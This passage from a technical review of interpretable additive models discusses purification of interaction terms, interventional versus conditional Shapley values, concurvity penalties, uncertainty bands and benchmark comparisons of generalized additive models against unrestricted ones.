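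*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) removes the ambiguity by defining an interaction as the part of the variation that single-feature effects can't explain. Its algorithm, purification, moves everything else out of the pair terms. For the loan model, with all four combinations equally common, it works as follows.

1. The pair table contains 0.8 for short history with high debts and 0 elsewhere. The row for short histories averages 0.4, so the algorithm subtracts 0.4 from that row and adds it to the curve for history.
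2. The column for high debts now averages 0.2 and the column for low debts −0.2. The algorithm moves these averages to the curve for debts, and all rows and columns of the table then average zero.
3. The curve for history is 0.4 for short histories and 0 for long ones. Its average, 0.2, moves to the baseline.

The purified model has a baseline of 0.2, adds or subtracts 0.2 for each feature, and has a pair term of +0.2 when both or neither of the risk factors are present and −0.2 when only one is. The second version of the model gives the same result.

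With unequal weights, correcting the columns can unbalance the rows, so the algorithm repeats the steps. Lengerich and colleagues prove that the remaining imbalance at least halves with each step. In models with larger groups, the algorithm starts with the largest groups and works down to the smaller ones.

The purified curves also depend on the weights. If the features are independent and only a tenth of applicants have high debts, the difference between a short and a long history is 0.08 on the purified curve, compared with 0.4 before. The model hasn't changed, but a short history now matters to fewer people. Lengerich and colleagues recommend weighting by the true data distribution. This has to be estimated, and they found that different estimates sometimes changed the curves considerably.

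Purification greatly changed boosted trees with two splits each, which don't fit single-feature effects first. In a model of Californian house prices, the unpurified heat map for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. In a model of reoffending risk, many single-feature effects had the opposite sign from those in models without pair terms, and purification brought the two sets of effects much closer together. Purification had less effect on models that fit the single-feature curves before the pairs, but the effect was not always small. In one such model, trained on intensive-care data, the curve for age hardly moved, while the curve for blood urea nitrogen, which appeared in many pairs, changed clearly.

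The purified curves were sometimes more jagged than the originals. Since purification does not change the predictions, this roughness must already have been in the pair terms, where it was harder to see.

### Several classes

A model that chooses among classes usually turns its scores $F_c$ into probabilities with the softmax,

$$p_c=\frac{e^{F_c}}{\sum_k e^{F_k}}.$$

Adding the same function $h(x_i)$ to every class score changes all the curves for feature $i$ but not the probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of each probability by $e^{h(x_i)}$.

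Suppose a model gives three illnesses equal probability for a 40-year-old patient, and at age 70 the curves for age are higher by 3, 2 and 1. All three curves rise, but the probabilities go from 33 percent each to 67, 24 and 9 percent, so two of the illnesses become less likely. Subtracting 2 from each change gives +1, 0 and −1, so age seems to have no effect on the second illness. Subtracting 2.5 instead gives +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and every curve moves in the same direction as its probability.

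*Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (2018) uses this freedom to correct the plots after training. The paper sets out two conditions that keep plots from being misleading, which two-class models already satisfy, and chooses the added functions so that a multiclass model satisfies them too. The added functions don't change the differences between classes, so in every version age contributes 1 to the log-odds of the first illness over the second.

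The Shapley loss in ViaSHAP doesn't remove this ambiguity when the scores go through a softmax. If each feature adds the same function of its own value to every class, and that function is zero at the feature's average, then hiding the feature removes exactly what it added. Neither the Shapley loss nor the prediction loss changes.

### Shapley values of a strictly additive model

The interventional Shapley values of a strictly additive model equal its centred shape functions. To prove this, write the score as $F(x)=\beta+\sum_j f_j(x_j)$. Interventional removal then gives

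$$v(S)=\beta+\sum_{j\in S}f_j(x_j)+\sum_{j\notin S}\mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)].$$

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so dependence among the hidden features doesn't affect $v$. Revealing feature $i$ changes $v$ by $f_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[f_i(X_i)]$ regardless of which features have already been revealed, so the average change over all orders of revealing them is also this amount. The proof holds for the score but not for the probability.

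Other attribution methods, which can disagree about ordinary networks, must give the same answer for a strictly additive model if they use the same reference input and follow three rules. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) considers methods that follow the first two: attributions sum to the difference in output between an input and a fixed reference input, and features that never affect the output get zero. If a function depends on only one feature, these rules give that feature the whole difference. The third rule is that attributions add up when functions are added. Feature $i$ of a strictly additive model therefore gets $f_i(x_i)-f_i(x_i')$, where $x_i'$ is its reference value.

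The proof fails under conditional removal, because revealing one feature changes the expected values of the others. For $F=x_1$ with standard normal features, the contribution assigned to $x_2$ is half the correlation times the value of $x_2$. At a correlation of 0.5 and the input (2, 1), this is 0.25, although the model does not use $x_2$ and the centred shape function of $x_2$ is zero.

### Recovering a model with interactions

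Bordt and von Luxburg extend the equality to models with interactions. Their $n$-Shapley values assign a number to every group of up to $n$ features. If a model is a sum of terms that each use at most $n$ features, its $n$-Shapley values under interventional removal are the terms of one such sum, regardless of how the features depend on each other. With $n=1$ this is the result above. With $n=2$ the explanation consists of one curve per feature and one heat map per pair, which together reproduce the model exactly.

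The theorem rests on a formula that defines a term for every group $S$:

$$f_S(x_S)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(L).$$

For a pair, this is $v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\emptyset)$. Bordt and von Luxburg have to show that the formula gives zero for every group larger than $n$. Each term of the original model leaves out at least one feature of such a group. Revealing that feature doesn't change the term's average, so the sets with the feature cancel against the same sets without it. Under conditional removal, this cancellation requires the features to be independent.

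The recovered terms may differ from those the model was trained with, because parts of a pair term can move into the single-feature curves. The formula gives one version of the terms, which isn't the purified version when features are correlated.

### One product, two splits

Let the score be $x_1x_2$, with the same correlation of 0.5 and the same input (2, 1). The score is 2 and the average score is 0.5, which leaves 1.5 to divide. The expected score depends on what is known and on how the unknown values are drawn:

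| Known features | Interventional removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1=2$ | 0 | 2 |
| $x_2=1$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

Under interventional removal, adding either feature first lowers the expected score from 0.5 to 0, because the other feature is then drawn independently of it and averages zero. Adding the second feature raises the score from 0 to 2. Averaged over both orders, each feature gets $\tfrac12(-0.5)+\tfrac12(2)=0.75$.

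Under conditional removal, $x_1=2$ makes us expect $x_2=1$, so the expected score is already 2, and then learning that $x_2=1$ doesn't change it. Learning $x_2=1$ first leaves the expected score at its average, 0.5. The feature $x_1$ therefore gets 1.5 in either order, and $x_2$ gets 0. But the model does use $x_2$, since setting it to 0 would lower the score from 2 to 0.

The table below shows how the two kinds of removal divide three scores at this input.

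| Score | Interventional ($x_1$, $x_2$) | Conditional ($x_1$, $x_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2, 0 | 1.75, 0.25 |
| $x_1+x_2$ | 2, 1 | 2.25, 0.75 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 0.75, 0.75 | 1.5, 0 |

### Which kind of removal?

Janzing and colleagues defend interventional removal with a causal argument, but Bordt and von Luxburg point out that the recovery theorem supports it on purely statistical grounds. One objection to interventional removal is that it evaluates the model on impossible combinations of feature values. This matters little for strictly additive models, because the calculation needs only the average of each feature's curve over that feature's own values, but the objection applies fully to networks whose contributions depend on context.

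Enouen and Liu prefer conditional removal. They argue that interventional removal gives too much weight to the model's algebraic form and too little to the data's statistical structure. They also note that Lundberg and Lee started from conditional averages and assumed independence as a simplification.

Duplicated features may be a better argument for conditional Shapley values. Conditional averages use only rows that can occur, so two models that agree on all such rows have the same conditional Shapley values. If $x_1=x_2=x$, the conditional values are $x$ for each feature in both $10x_1-8x_2$ and $x_1+x_2$. The interventional values are $10x$ and $-8x$ for the first model, and $x$ and $x$ for the second. Conditional values therefore avoid the ambiguity of concurvity, but only because they don't depend on how the two models differ.

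These contributions also change when only the data change, so the same model has different contributions in two hospitals where the features are correlated differently. For a strictly additive model, moving to a new population shifts each feature's interventional values by a constant but does not change the shape of its curve.

An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model uses postcode needs interventional values, while someone who wants to know how much knowing an applicant's postcode helps predict the score needs conditional values.

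### Training for conditional Shapley values

Enouen and Liu's method, InstaSHAP, trains an additive model with pair or larger terms so that its conditional Shapley values can be read off in one pass. Ordinary training always adds up all the terms. InstaSHAP hides random features during training and includes a term only if all of its features are visible. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[\bigl(F(x;S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S}\phi_T(x_T)\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

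where $F(x;S)$ is the expected output given the visible features and $S$ follows KernelSHAP's distribution. (The formula assumes scores that average zero.) A separate model, trained on rows with hidden features, supplies estimates of $F(x;S)$.

When only $x_1$ is visible, its curve alone has to predict the output, so it learns the average output at each value of $x_1$. A pair term learns the error that remains after adding the two features' curves. If the model includes every group of features it needs, its terms are those of the conditional decomposition. Dividing each term equally among its features then gives the Shapley values.

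For the product at (2, 1), these terms are 1.5 for $x_1$, 0 for $x_2$ and 0 for the pair, which gives the conditional split of 1.5 and 0. Purification gives 1.2, 0 and 0.3 for the same function. For $F=x_1$, InstaSHAP's terms are 2, 0.5 and −0.5, so a reader who looked only at the curves would think that $F$ depends on $x_2$. The curves show how well each feature predicts the output, rather than how the original model uses it.

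FastSHAP also learns to output Shapley values, but it lets every contribution depend on the whole row. In Enouen and Liu's simulations with ten features, InstaSHAP approximated the true values with consistently lower error than FastSHAP. The simulations suited InstaSHAP because the features were correlated only in pairs and the outcome was a sum of small products, so a few small terms could represent everything.

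### What one contribution reveals

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether attributions show how a model responds to changes in a feature, such as whether an applicant's score would rise if they earned more. Any test for this has one accuracy rate when the true answer is yes and another when it is no. For a coin toss, the two rates add up to 1. The paper proves that a test based only on the attributions at one input can't guarantee a higher sum across all the models a user considers possible.

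The theorem requires an attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear means that, in a strictly additive model, each feature gets the same attribution as it would if its curve were the entire model. Interventional Shapley values satisfy both conditions, and so do the centred contributions of a neural additive model. Conditional Shapley values aren't linear in this sense when features are correlated, because they give $x_2$ credit even when the model is $F=x_1$, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover them.

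There are two further premises. First, the feature must be able to vary around the input, and some of the reference data must lie further away. This holds for most continuous features but not for yes-or-no ones. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight pieces elsewhere. The class of strictly additive models doesn't meet the second premise if it is read literally, because some of those combinations contain interactions.

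The conclusion still holds for them, because a single curve provides a counterexample. Suppose income is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the applicant earns 50. The curves $(x-50)/50$ and $(50-x)/50$ both average zero and contribute 0 for this applicant, but one rises with income and the other falls. Conversely, adding 1 to either curve above an income of 80 raises its average by 0.2 and so lowers the applicant's contribution to −0.2, although the response to a small raise stays the same. If we know that the curve is a straight line, we can find its slope by dividing a nonzero contribution by the applicant's distance from the average income.

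Such failures also occur outside contrived worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues consider the curves $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Under a mild condition on the data, the sign of the attribution at $x=1$ disagrees with the direction of the curve in at least a quarter of cases. In their experiments with ordinary neural networks, SHAP and the gradient-based method Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing when used to tell whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. On simple tabular data, the plain gradient could do better.

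The theorem does not apply to a strictly additive model if the user looks at the whole curve instead of one bar, because the theorem allows only the attributions at a single input. Enouen and Liu similarly argue that, for Shapley values in general, one can answer these tests by varying a feature and following its Shapley value. When features interact, this can give the wrong direction for the feature's effect. Let $F=-0.75x_1+x_1x_2$, with independent features that average zero, and keep $x_2$ at 1. The score is then $0.25x_1$, which rises with $x_1$. But the Shapley value of $x_1$ is $-0.75x_1+0.5x_1x_2=-0.25x_1$, which falls. The other half of the interaction is in the contribution of $x_2$, which rises by more than the contribution of $x_1$ falls.

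The same can happen in ViaSHAP or ShapPFN, even if their contributions are exact Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model repeatedly with changed inputs. For a context-dependent network, this means rerunning it with the new income and comparing the total scores, not the two contributions of income.

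## Controlled experiments: known effects and repeated training

The theory shows that different curves can fit the same data, but not how often this happens in practice. To study this, researchers either simulate outcomes from known curves and check whether a model recovers them, or fit the same data repeatedly, with different algorithms or random starting weights, and compare the results.

### Equally accurate models with different curves

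Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, fitted nine kinds of strictly additive model, none of them a neural additive model, to ten classification datasets with between 457 and 284,807 cases. Two were the explainable boosting machine, which cycles through the features as it adds trees, and a greedy version that always adds the next tree to the feature that reduces the error most. Another two were smooth splines and the fused lasso additive model, which fits step functions and penalises every step, so many of its curves are flat. The rest were a version of the boosting program XGBoost limited to single-split trees, a second XGBoost variant and three forms of logistic regression.

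Averaged over the ten datasets, the ordinary boosting machine, XGBoost, splines and the fused lasso had areas under the ROC curve within 0.2 percentage points of one another. The curves they learned for individual features differed much more. On data about reoffending among 6,172 defendants in Florida, the greedy boosting machine (74.5 percent area under the ROC curve) showed almost no effect of race, while the splines (74.3 percent) showed a strong one. The fused lasso (74.2 percent) showed no effect of length of stay, but in the spline model risk rose steeply with it.

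A model that prefers to use few features, like the greedy model, can capture a pattern involving race through other features that are correlated with it. Someone auditing only that model might therefore conclude that race plays no part in the data. A flat race curve shows only that the model adds nothing for race itself. Defendants of different races with otherwise similar histories may still get different scores, because the correlated features may differ.

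### What sparse models miss about small groups

A sparse model, one that relies on few features, can also drop a feature that matters only to a small group. Chang and colleagues compared the prediction loss of the ordinary boosting machine with that of the greedy version, and with that of an ordinary version trained without race. The table shows the change in loss for some groups in the reoffending data and in Adult, a census dataset used to predict income:

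| Group | People | Greedy version | Race left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, everyone | 6,172 | +0.5% | +0.1% |
| White | 2,103 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian | 31 | +6.5% | +6.1% |
| Native American | 11 | −2.3% | +1.4% |
| Adult, everyone | 32,561 | +5.3% | +0.2% |
| White | 27,816 | +5.2% | 0.0% |
| Indian/Eskimo | 311 | +7.1% | +5.6% |
| Other | 271 | +19.1% | +1.0% |

The reoffending figures for the smallest groups are very weak evidence, because a few people could account for them. They are also inconsistent. Leaving out sex instead of race lowered the loss for the 11 Native Americans by 5.3 percent. On Adult, the greedy version was worse for nearly everyone, so its higher loss for small groups is only partly due to their size.

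Leaving race out of the model for the Adult dataset gives better evidence, since only one feature changes and the groups are larger. The loss rose by 5.6 percent for the 311 people in the Indian/Eskimo group but hardly at all overall. Their extra loss is about 0.04 percent of the total, so keeping a feature for their benefit makes almost no difference to an algorithm that minimises average loss.

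Chang and colleagues therefore count the use of many features as an advantage in their final ranking, which puts the two tree-based methods first. Someone who wanted a short list of influential features would judge the use of many features differently.

### Recovering known curves

To test which algorithms recover the right curves, Chang and colleagues fitted five additive models to each of six real datasets. They then kept the features but replaced the outcomes with ones generated by each fitted model. This gave 30 datasets with known curves and realistic correlations among the features.

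Algorithms did best on data generated by a model of their own kind. Splines recovered smooth curves well and stepped curves badly, and the fused lasso did the reverse. Since nobody knows which kind of curve a real dataset has, Chang and colleagues scored each algorithm by its worst result over the five generators. The fused lasso averaged 54 out of 100 and XGBoost 52, followed by the ordinary boosting machine at 38, splines at 35 and the greedy boosting machine at 23. A score of 100 means the best of the algorithms on a given dataset and 0 the worst, so the scores don't measure how close even the best curves were to the truth.

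Accuracy was an especially poor guide to how well splines recovered the curves. Among the six algorithms that Chang and colleagues compared on this point, splines ranked well for accuracy but dropped the most in rank for recovery.

At least some of the jumps in tree-based models' risk curves for intensive-care patients could come from the way these models fit data, rather than from how doctors treat patients. The boosting machine's curve for systolic blood pressure has dips in the risk of death near 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attribute to doctors starting more aggressive treatment at round numbers. Agarwal and colleagues found jumps at the same three values with neural additive models and gave the same explanation. But when Chang and colleagues generated outcomes from a smooth spline curve, the tree-based models still produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. The agreement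 with neural additive models is weaker evidence for the treatment explanation than it seems, because Agarwal and colleagues designed their exp-centred units to fit jumps.

These models can also fail to recover the true curves when the true function is additive. In the multitask experiment of Agarwal and colleagues, the six tasks differed in one curve, which was a fast wave, $\sin(10x)$ or $\cos(15x)$, or the sum of the two, with either sign. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, these waves have an average variance of about 0.64. With 2,500 training cases, the separately trained models had an average squared error about 0.39 above the noise variance (assuming the noise has a standard deviation of 5/6), so they must have missed a large part of the waves. The multitask models had a lower error in 119 of 120 comparisons, and their plotted curves followed the true ones closely.

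Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles*, tested whether a model can detect that a feature has no effect. They generated 1,000 cases with four independent features, three with smooth effects and the fourth with none. A standard neural additive model with exp-centred units fitted jumpy curves that followed the noise, even for the fourth feature. Their Bayesian version fitted curves close to the true ones, and its curve for the fourth feature was flat.

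All these simulations generate the outcome from an additive function, which favours additive models because there is a correct set of curves to find. Real data with interactions may have no such set. Curves that stay the same across training runs can also be wrong. An additive model trained repeatedly to predict the product of two correlated features would learn the same misleading U-shaped curves each time.

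Thielmann and colleagues include interactions and report that NAMformer still detects the single-feature effects. However, they look for marginal effects, which for correlated features include the effects of other features. A model that correctly assigned no effect to an irrelevant feature could therefore fail this test.

### Penalising correlated contributions

When features are correlated, a model can give them large contributions that mostly cancel out. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, discourage this concurvity by adding a penalty to the training loss:

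$$R=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl|\operatorname{Corr}\bigl(f_i(X_i),f_j(X_j)\bigr)\bigr| .$$

The penalty is the average absolute correlation between the contributions of two features, over all pairs. It lies between 0 and 1, and a weight $\lambda$ sets how much it counts relative to prediction error. If the features are independent, their contributions are already uncorrelated, so the penalty has almost no effect.

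In the simplest test, the outcome was $x_1$, and a second feature $x_2$ had no effect of its own. When the two features were identical, unpenalised networks used both, while penalised ones mostly used only one, which was equally likely to be either. When the correlation was 0.9, penalised networks used $x_1$ more often than $x_2$. So the penalty could help find the right feature only when the data distinguished the two.

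Siems and colleagues prove that uncorrelated curves can't cancel out to a constant, but this doesn't make the fitted curves unique. Suppose again that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are identical, with values spread symmetrically around zero, and the outcome is $x_1$. One curve could equal the feature's value when that value is above 1 or below −1 and be zero otherwise, while the other curve equals the value only between −1 and 1. The two contributions always add up to the right answer and have zero correlation, so both the prediction error and the penalty are zero. Swapping the curves works equally well. Siems and colleagues' plots for identical features show something similar, with contributions that are uncorrelated but clearly nonlinearly related.

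A harder test used seven strongly related features, of which only $x_1$, $x_5$ and $x_6$ entered the formula for the outcome. Siems and colleagues trained 20 networks in each setting and reported feature importance, the average size of a feature's centred contribution, for the best-fitting one:

| Feature | In the formula? | No penalty | Correlation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | yes | 0.129 | 0.132 |
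| $x_6$ | yes | 0.097 | 0.125 |
| $x_5$ | yes | 0.043 | 0.088 |
| $x_2$ | no | 0.053 | 0.070 |
| $x_4$ | no | 0.066 | 0.002 |
| $x_3$ | no | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| $x_7$ | no | 0.004 | 0.006 |

They conclude that the penalty correctly identified the three features. It did put them in the top three places and almost eliminated $x_4$. But $x_2$, which isn't in the formula, became more important than before and ended up not far behind $x_5$. Someone who didn't know the formula would have no reason to treat $x_5$ as relevant and $x_2$ as irrelevant. The variance explained fell from 80.8 to 79.3 percent.

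On the Californian housing data, Siems and colleagues trained 60 networks with the penalty and 60 without. Without it, the contributions of population and number of households largely cancelled each other out, whereas with it both were small. The curve for median income, which is mostly uncorrelated with the other features, hardly changed. Feature importance varied less between runs overall with the penalty. For correlated pairs such as longitude and latitude, however, it fell into two clusters, because the penalty encourages a network to rely on one feature of the pair, and which one can differ between runs.

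The root mean squared error rose from about 0.58 to 0.64, or roughly 10 percent. Part of this increase may come from suppressing real effects. If the outcome is $x_1+x_2$ and the features have a correlation of 0.9, the true contributions also have a correlation of 0.9, so the correct model is penalized. A model that uses only $1.9x_1$ avoids the penalty and still explains 95 percent of the variance. The small experiments can't reveal this problem because they have a single true feature. It could easily arise with house prices, since a house's location depends on both longitude and latitude.

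### Do the uncertainty bands cover the truth?

A model can show how uncertain each curve is instead of choosing one set of curves. Bouchiat and colleagues do this with a Laplace approximation, which treats the training loss near the final weights as a bowl. Where the bowl is flat, the weights could change without making the fit much worse, so the curve is uncertain. They also use the data to estimate a separate regularisation strength for each feature's subnetwork, which can switch off a subnetwork that contributes little.

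In the simulation with four features, the bands look reasonable around the true curves, but Bouchiat and colleagues don't report how often such bands contain the true curve across repeated datasets. They report that the model's predictions are usually better calibrated than the standard version's. But predictions can be well calibrated even if the model divides credit wrongly among correlated features, because errors in those features' curves can cancel out.

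The bands may also have poor coverage for correlated features, because the method computes each subnetwork's uncertainty while holding the others fixed. Bouchiat and colleagues chose this approach because one curve can shift up and another down by the same amount without changing the sum, and they wanted the bands to show only uncertainty about shape. In their example, two numbers should add up to 20. Under their assumptions, each number has a standard deviation of about 7.1 if both can vary, but only 1.0 if the other is fixed.

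Centring removes shifts of this kind, but when features are correlated, a change in one slope can still be offset by a change in the other. In a linear regression on two features with correlation $r$, holding one slope fixed makes the standard deviation of the other too small by a factor of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. A band of two standard deviations should contain the true slope about 95 percent of the time, but a band computed this way would contain it about 62 percent of the time at a correlation of 0.9, and 22 percent at 0.99. The simulation used independent features, so it couldn't detect this problem.

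The bands can leave out an effect that the model assigns to a related feature, as happened in Bouchiat and colleagues' intensive-care model. Its inputs included sodium, bicarbonate and the anion gap, but not chloride. The anion gap is a blood measurement equal to sodium minus the sum of chloride and bicarbonate. The model assigned the risk of low bicarbonate to the anion gap, so the bicarbonate curve was flat. When Bouchiat and colleagues removed the anion gap and retrained the model, the bicarbonate curve rose at low values. The original flat curve accurately described that model, but a doctor could misread it as evidence that low bicarbonate is harmless.

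Training many networks and plotting all their curves, as Agarwal and colleagues do, has a different weakness, which is that the curves may agree only because training tends to find the same solution. Bouchiat and colleagues found that ensembles of ordinary subnetworks tended to produce nearly identical curves, and that exp-centred units only partly restored the variety.

### The set of near-optimal models

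In *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023) look for all the additive models that fit almost as well as the best one. Their models are step functions, with one coefficient for each range of a feature's values. They include a model if its loss, with complexity penalties added, is below a threshold, usually 1 percent above the minimum.

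For fixed ranges, the set is convex, and Zhong and colleagues approximate it with an ellipsoid:

$$(\omega-\omega_c)^\top Q\,(\omega-\omega_c)\le 1 .$$

Here $\omega$ holds all the coefficients, $\omega_c$ is the centre of the ellipsoid and the matrix $Q$ sets its shape. The method starts from the curvature of the loss at the best model, then adjusts the ellipsoid to make it as large as possible while keeping nearly all of it inside the true set. Unlike the separate bands of Bouchiat and colleagues, the ellipsoid includes trade-offs between features.

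This makes it possible to calculate the lowest and highest importance of each feature among the good models. In data on diabetes, blood glucose was the most important feature by both measures, so even the good model that used it least still depended on it. Holding the other features' curves fixed lowered the highest importance values but barely changed the lowest ones. An analysis that ignores trade-offs between features would therefore understate how important a feature can be in an equally good model.

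The set also shows which details of a curve can change without excluding the model. The best diabetes model's risk curve jumped at a blood pressure of about 60. Zhong and colleagues found another model in the set whose curve fell steadily instead. But when they tried to remove the jump by raising one side to a specified height, the resulting model was outside the set, and the closest model in the set kept a small jump.

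A model in this set isn't necessarily a plausible description of the truth. Suppose the average loss is 0.3 per patient across 24,508 patients, the number in Chang and colleagues' intensive-care data. A 1 percent increase in loss then lowers the log-likelihood by about 74, making the data $e^{74}$ times less probable under the worse model. A Bayesian analysis would practically rule out that model unless the prior very strongly favored it. Bayesian bands narrow with more data, but a set defined by a fixed percentage increase in loss doesn't shrink to a single model. A hospital can use the set to see which models it could adopt with little loss of accuracy, but not to judge which curves could be true.

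Zhong and colleagues also examined a sharp dip in the intensive-care data, at a blood-oxygen ratio of about 330. Of 10,000 models sampled from the ellipsoid, 7,012 had a drop there, and some of the others had a rise. The 70 percent isn't the probability that the dip is real. If the samples are spread evenly over an ellipsoid with 50 coefficients, for example, more than 99 percent of them lie in the outer tenth of its radius, where models are only just good enough to be included.

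Zhong and colleagues suggest that the dip is unstable because its range contains only 0.012 percent of the cases, or about three patients in a dataset of that size. This is hard to reconcile with how Agarwal and colleagues and Chang and colleagues explain a drop at 332. They say that many healthier patients had no measurement and that missing values were filled in with the average, 332, so the range containing it should hold many patients. Zhong and colleagues may have prepared the data differently, or their narrow range may lie next to the filled-in value. If they prepared the data differently, the drop at 332 could be a stable feature of the data and still have nothing to do with blood oxygen.

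## Benchmarks: how much accuracy additivity costs

The accuracy lost by using a strictly additive model depends mostly on the data. The loss is close to zero for detecting card fraud, but for predicting bicycle hires such a model can have twice the error of one that includes terms for pairs of features. The measured loss also depends on how accurate the unrestricted models used for comparison are, and these have improved since the first neural additive models.

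### The original results

Agarwal and colleagues compared neural additive models on four datasets with explainable boosting machines, which are also additive, and with XGBoost and ordinary deep networks, which can combine features freely. They trained each model on four fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had served as the test set. They report the area under the curve (AUC) for classification, where 1 is perfect, and root mean squared error for regression, where lower is better.

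| Data | Neural additive model | Explainable boosting machine | XGBoost | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care deaths (MIMIC-II), area | 0.830 | 0.835 | 0.844 | 0.832 |
| Card fraud, area | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.981 | 0.978 |
| Californian house prices, error | 0.562 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.492 |
| Credit scores, error | 3.490 | 3.512 | 3.345 | 3.324 |

The restriction did not measurably reduce accuracy on card fraud. On the intensive-care data, the neural additive model was less accurate than XGBoost but as accurate as the ordinary network. It did worst on house prices. Errors there are in units of $100,000, so a typical error was about $56,000 instead of $49,000.

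These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because XGBoost can do much better on the housing data. *Neural Additive Experts* reports an error of 0.443 for XGBoost, down from 0.532, and 0.572 for the neural additive model, about the same as before. The gap between the neural additive model and the best unrestricted model therefore grew from 0.070 to 0.129, mostly because the best unrestricted model's error fell.

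### What pair terms recover

*Neural Additive Experts* compares six strictly additive models, four models with pair terms and three unrestricted ones on six datasets. The table gives the best result in each group, along with the paper's own design, in which a gate mixes several curves per feature:

| Data | Strictly additive | With pair terms | Neural additive experts | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
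| House prices, error | 0.558 | 0.476 | 0.451 | 0.443 |
| Release year of songs, squared error | 85.1 | 79.0 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
| MIMIC-II deaths, area | 0.835 | 0.848 | 0.847 | 0.844 |
| MIMIC-III deaths, area | 0.814 | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.828 |
| Income, area | 0.927 | 0.928 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Card fraud, area | 0.982 | 0.986 | 0.982 | 0.981 |

The strictly additive models are clearly less accurate than the unrestricted models on the two regression tasks, and adding pair terms closes about 70 percent of the gap on both. On the four classification tasks, the strictly additive models' area under the curve is at most 0.014 below the best result, which is not much more than the variation between test runs. This measure may understate the loss, because a model that misses an interaction can still rank the cases in almost the same order.

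Koike ran the same explainable boosting machine with and without pair terms, which isolates their effect better than comparing different models. Pair terms halved the error on hourly bicycle hires, from 99.8 to 49.4, and cut the error on house prices from 0.550 to 0.462. On census data about income, the area under the curve rose only from 0.928 to 0.929, and on a diabetes survey from 0.829 to 0.831. Plain logistic regression already reached 0.825 on the diabetes data, so allowing each feature a nonlinear effect also added little.

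Koike's own model, BAM, uses 15 pair terms and restricts each one to a single hill or valley. On bicycle hires, its error was 66.0, so it kept about two thirds of the gain from pair terms. On house prices, its error was 0.589, worse than the boosting machine without pair terms, and on the diabetes data it was no better than logistic regression. Restricting the shapes can therefore reduce accuracy as much as leaving out interactions. Koike did not tune any of the models, which may have affected some more than others.

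Pair terms are not always enough. In kin8nm, a dataset from a simulated robot arm, the position of the hand depends on several joint angles at once. Thielmann and colleagues include a dataset labelled K8, which appears to be kin8nm. If its outcome has a variance of 1, as seems likely from the errors, a classical additive model with splines explained 44 percent of the variance, a boosting machine with pair terms explained 59 percent, and a neural additive model with an extra network that takes in all the features explained 92 percent.

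That comparison also shows how easily one can mistake a training problem for accuracy lost to additivity. On K8, the plain neural additive model explained only 7 percent of the variance, while the spline model explained 44 percent. Both models are strictly additive, so additivity can't account for the difference.

Another problem is that Thielmann and colleagues report nearly identical errors for boosting machines with and without pair terms on most datasets, including house prices, where Koike found a large difference. The standard software adds pair terms by default, so the version listed without them may have included them anyway. If so, these results understate how much accuracy is lost by requiring strict additivity.

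### Larger comparisons

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues (2025) found additive models competitive with unrestricted ones. The comparison used 20 datasets, half for yes-or-no classification and half for regression. It tested seven additive models against linear models, decision trees and five unrestricted models, including random forests and the boosted-tree programs XGBoost and CatBoost.

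Dimitriadis and colleagues tested a new model on TALENT, a collection of 300 datasets with published results for about 30 models. The model has one term for each feature and one for each pair of features. It builds these terms from splines at three levels of detail, using products of the single-feature splines for the pairs. It ranked 11th of 29 on the 100 regression datasets and 7th of 32 on both the 120 two-class and the 80 multiclass datasets.

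This ranking is the broadest evidence that pair terms are enough for many tables, although ranks don't show how much accuracy separates the models. The model may even be at a disadvantage, because Dimitriadis and colleagues did not tune it and coded categories as evenly spaced numbers, which imposes an arbitrary order. The ranking provides little evidence about strict additivity, though, and versions without pair terms did worse on every dataset in their trials.

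The new model explained more variance than LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree program, on 23 of 40 regression datasets with only numerical features. On kin8nm, it explained 61 percent and LightGBM explained 82 percent, even though the new model included every pair of features.

Using every pair also makes the model much harder to read, and this accuracy doesn't carry over to a model with a few selected pairs that someone could inspect.

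### Predicting in regions without training data

An additive model might predict better on unfamiliar combinations of feature values, because it can learn each feature's curve from cases whose other features differ. To test this, Dimitriadis and colleagues cut a connected region out of each of the 40 datasets, trained on the cases outside it and tested on the cases inside. A search algorithm placed the region where a simpler model, usually one that averages the nearest training cases, predicted worst. They measured how far $R^2$, the share of variance explained, fell compared with an ordinary test.

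On the 22 datasets kept for the final comparison, the additive model's $R^2$ fell by 0.25 less on average than LightGBM's (95 percent interval 0.05 to 0.49), and it fell less on 18 of the 22. But two datasets account for 62 percent of the total advantage, and the median advantage is 0.12. On one of the two, laptop prices, the additive model had an $R^2$ of −0.01 and LightGBM had −2.36. A negative $R^2$ means a model predicts worse than a constant equal to the average outcome, so neither model was useful there.

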